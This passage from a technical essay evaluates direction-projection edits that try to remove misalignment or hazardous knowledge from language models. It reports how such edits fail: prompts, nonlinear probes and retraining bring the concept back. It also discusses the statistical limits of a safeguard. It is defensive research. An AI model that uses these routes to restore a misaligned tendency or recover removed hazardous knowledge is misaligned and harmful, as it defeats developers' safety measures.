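A trait can also seem gone when it is only harder to trigger with ordinary questions. Nadaf tested for this by projecting the misalignment subspace out of a model's weights and then adding it back to the activations in increasing doses. If the edit had removed what the later layers respond to, a larger dose should have been necessary, but the edited model became misaligned at the same dose as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. A suitable prompt could also bring back the misaligned tendency.

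Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove with a mean-difference direction than a general tendency such as misalignment. The average difference between texts about dangerous biology and texts about harmless biology mainly captures the subject matter. The individual facts vary from text to text, so they largely cancel out in the average. Projecting out this difference could prevent a linear probe from recognising the topic while leaving the facts in the weights.

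A projection applied while the model runs also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without it. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the activations by P builds the projection into the weights, but later fine-tuning can make the model write along δ again. The appropriate test is therefore relearning, which involves fine-tuning the edited model on a small amount of related material and comparing how quickly it regains the ability with how quickly a model that never had the ability learns it. If the edited model were much faster, that would show that the edit had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

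### A measuring tool or a safeguard

The case for optimism is that, across these experiments, a mean difference often captures part of how models represent safety-relevant concepts. Removing one direction halved misalignment, while removing a random direction had no effect. Shifting an average prevented more than a third of the captions with invented objects. Such an edit takes minutes to compute and leaves the rest of the model mostly intact, so it is useful for research and as one modest protection among several.

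Sceptics can accept all of this and still object to calling it a guarantee. The theorem assumes a linear reader and a fixed distribution of activations, but a capable model is nonlinear and further training changes the distribution. Someone trying to recover the concept can also choose a method the developer never tested. Experiments support each of these objections. For example, nonlinear probes have read a concept after LEACE, and misalignment has come back along new features.

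The optimists are right about measurement and the sceptics about protection.

The edit doesn't have to remove a concept completely to be useful for measurement. If removing δ makes misaligned answers much rarer, and a fair control doesn't, then the behaviour depended partly on δ. This conclusion holds even if a nonlinear probe can still detect the concept.

Nadaf's control removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the real one, but didn't match how much of the activation variance it carried. A few random dimensions out of 5,120 carry well under 1% of the variance on average, so removing them would hardly disturb any behaviour. A stricter control would remove random directions that carry as much variance as the ones under test.

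A direction can also help predict problems before they appear in behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt measured how strongly the training loss depended on movement along the misalignment direction in four fine-tuned models. The slopes were 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme sports, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The shares of misaligned answers followed the same order, at 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. Four cases would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, so this screening test is promising but not yet dependable.

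A safeguard has to meet a higher standard, because the cases it misses are the ones that matter. Even if none of n independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 2,100 answers in Nadaf's experiment, that is 0.14%. But those answers aren't independent, because they came from only 83 groups of related prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to go wrong together. If we count groups instead of answers, up to 3.6% of new kinds of prompt could still produce misaligned answers.

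A developer who wants to rely on the edit would therefore need to test many more kinds of prompt, refit the direction whenever the model changes, and repeat the behavioural tests after further fine-tuning. If outsiders can obtain the weights, the developer should also test whether deliberate retraining can bring the concept back. Checking first that a linear probe performs at chance is a quick way to catch a faulty edit.
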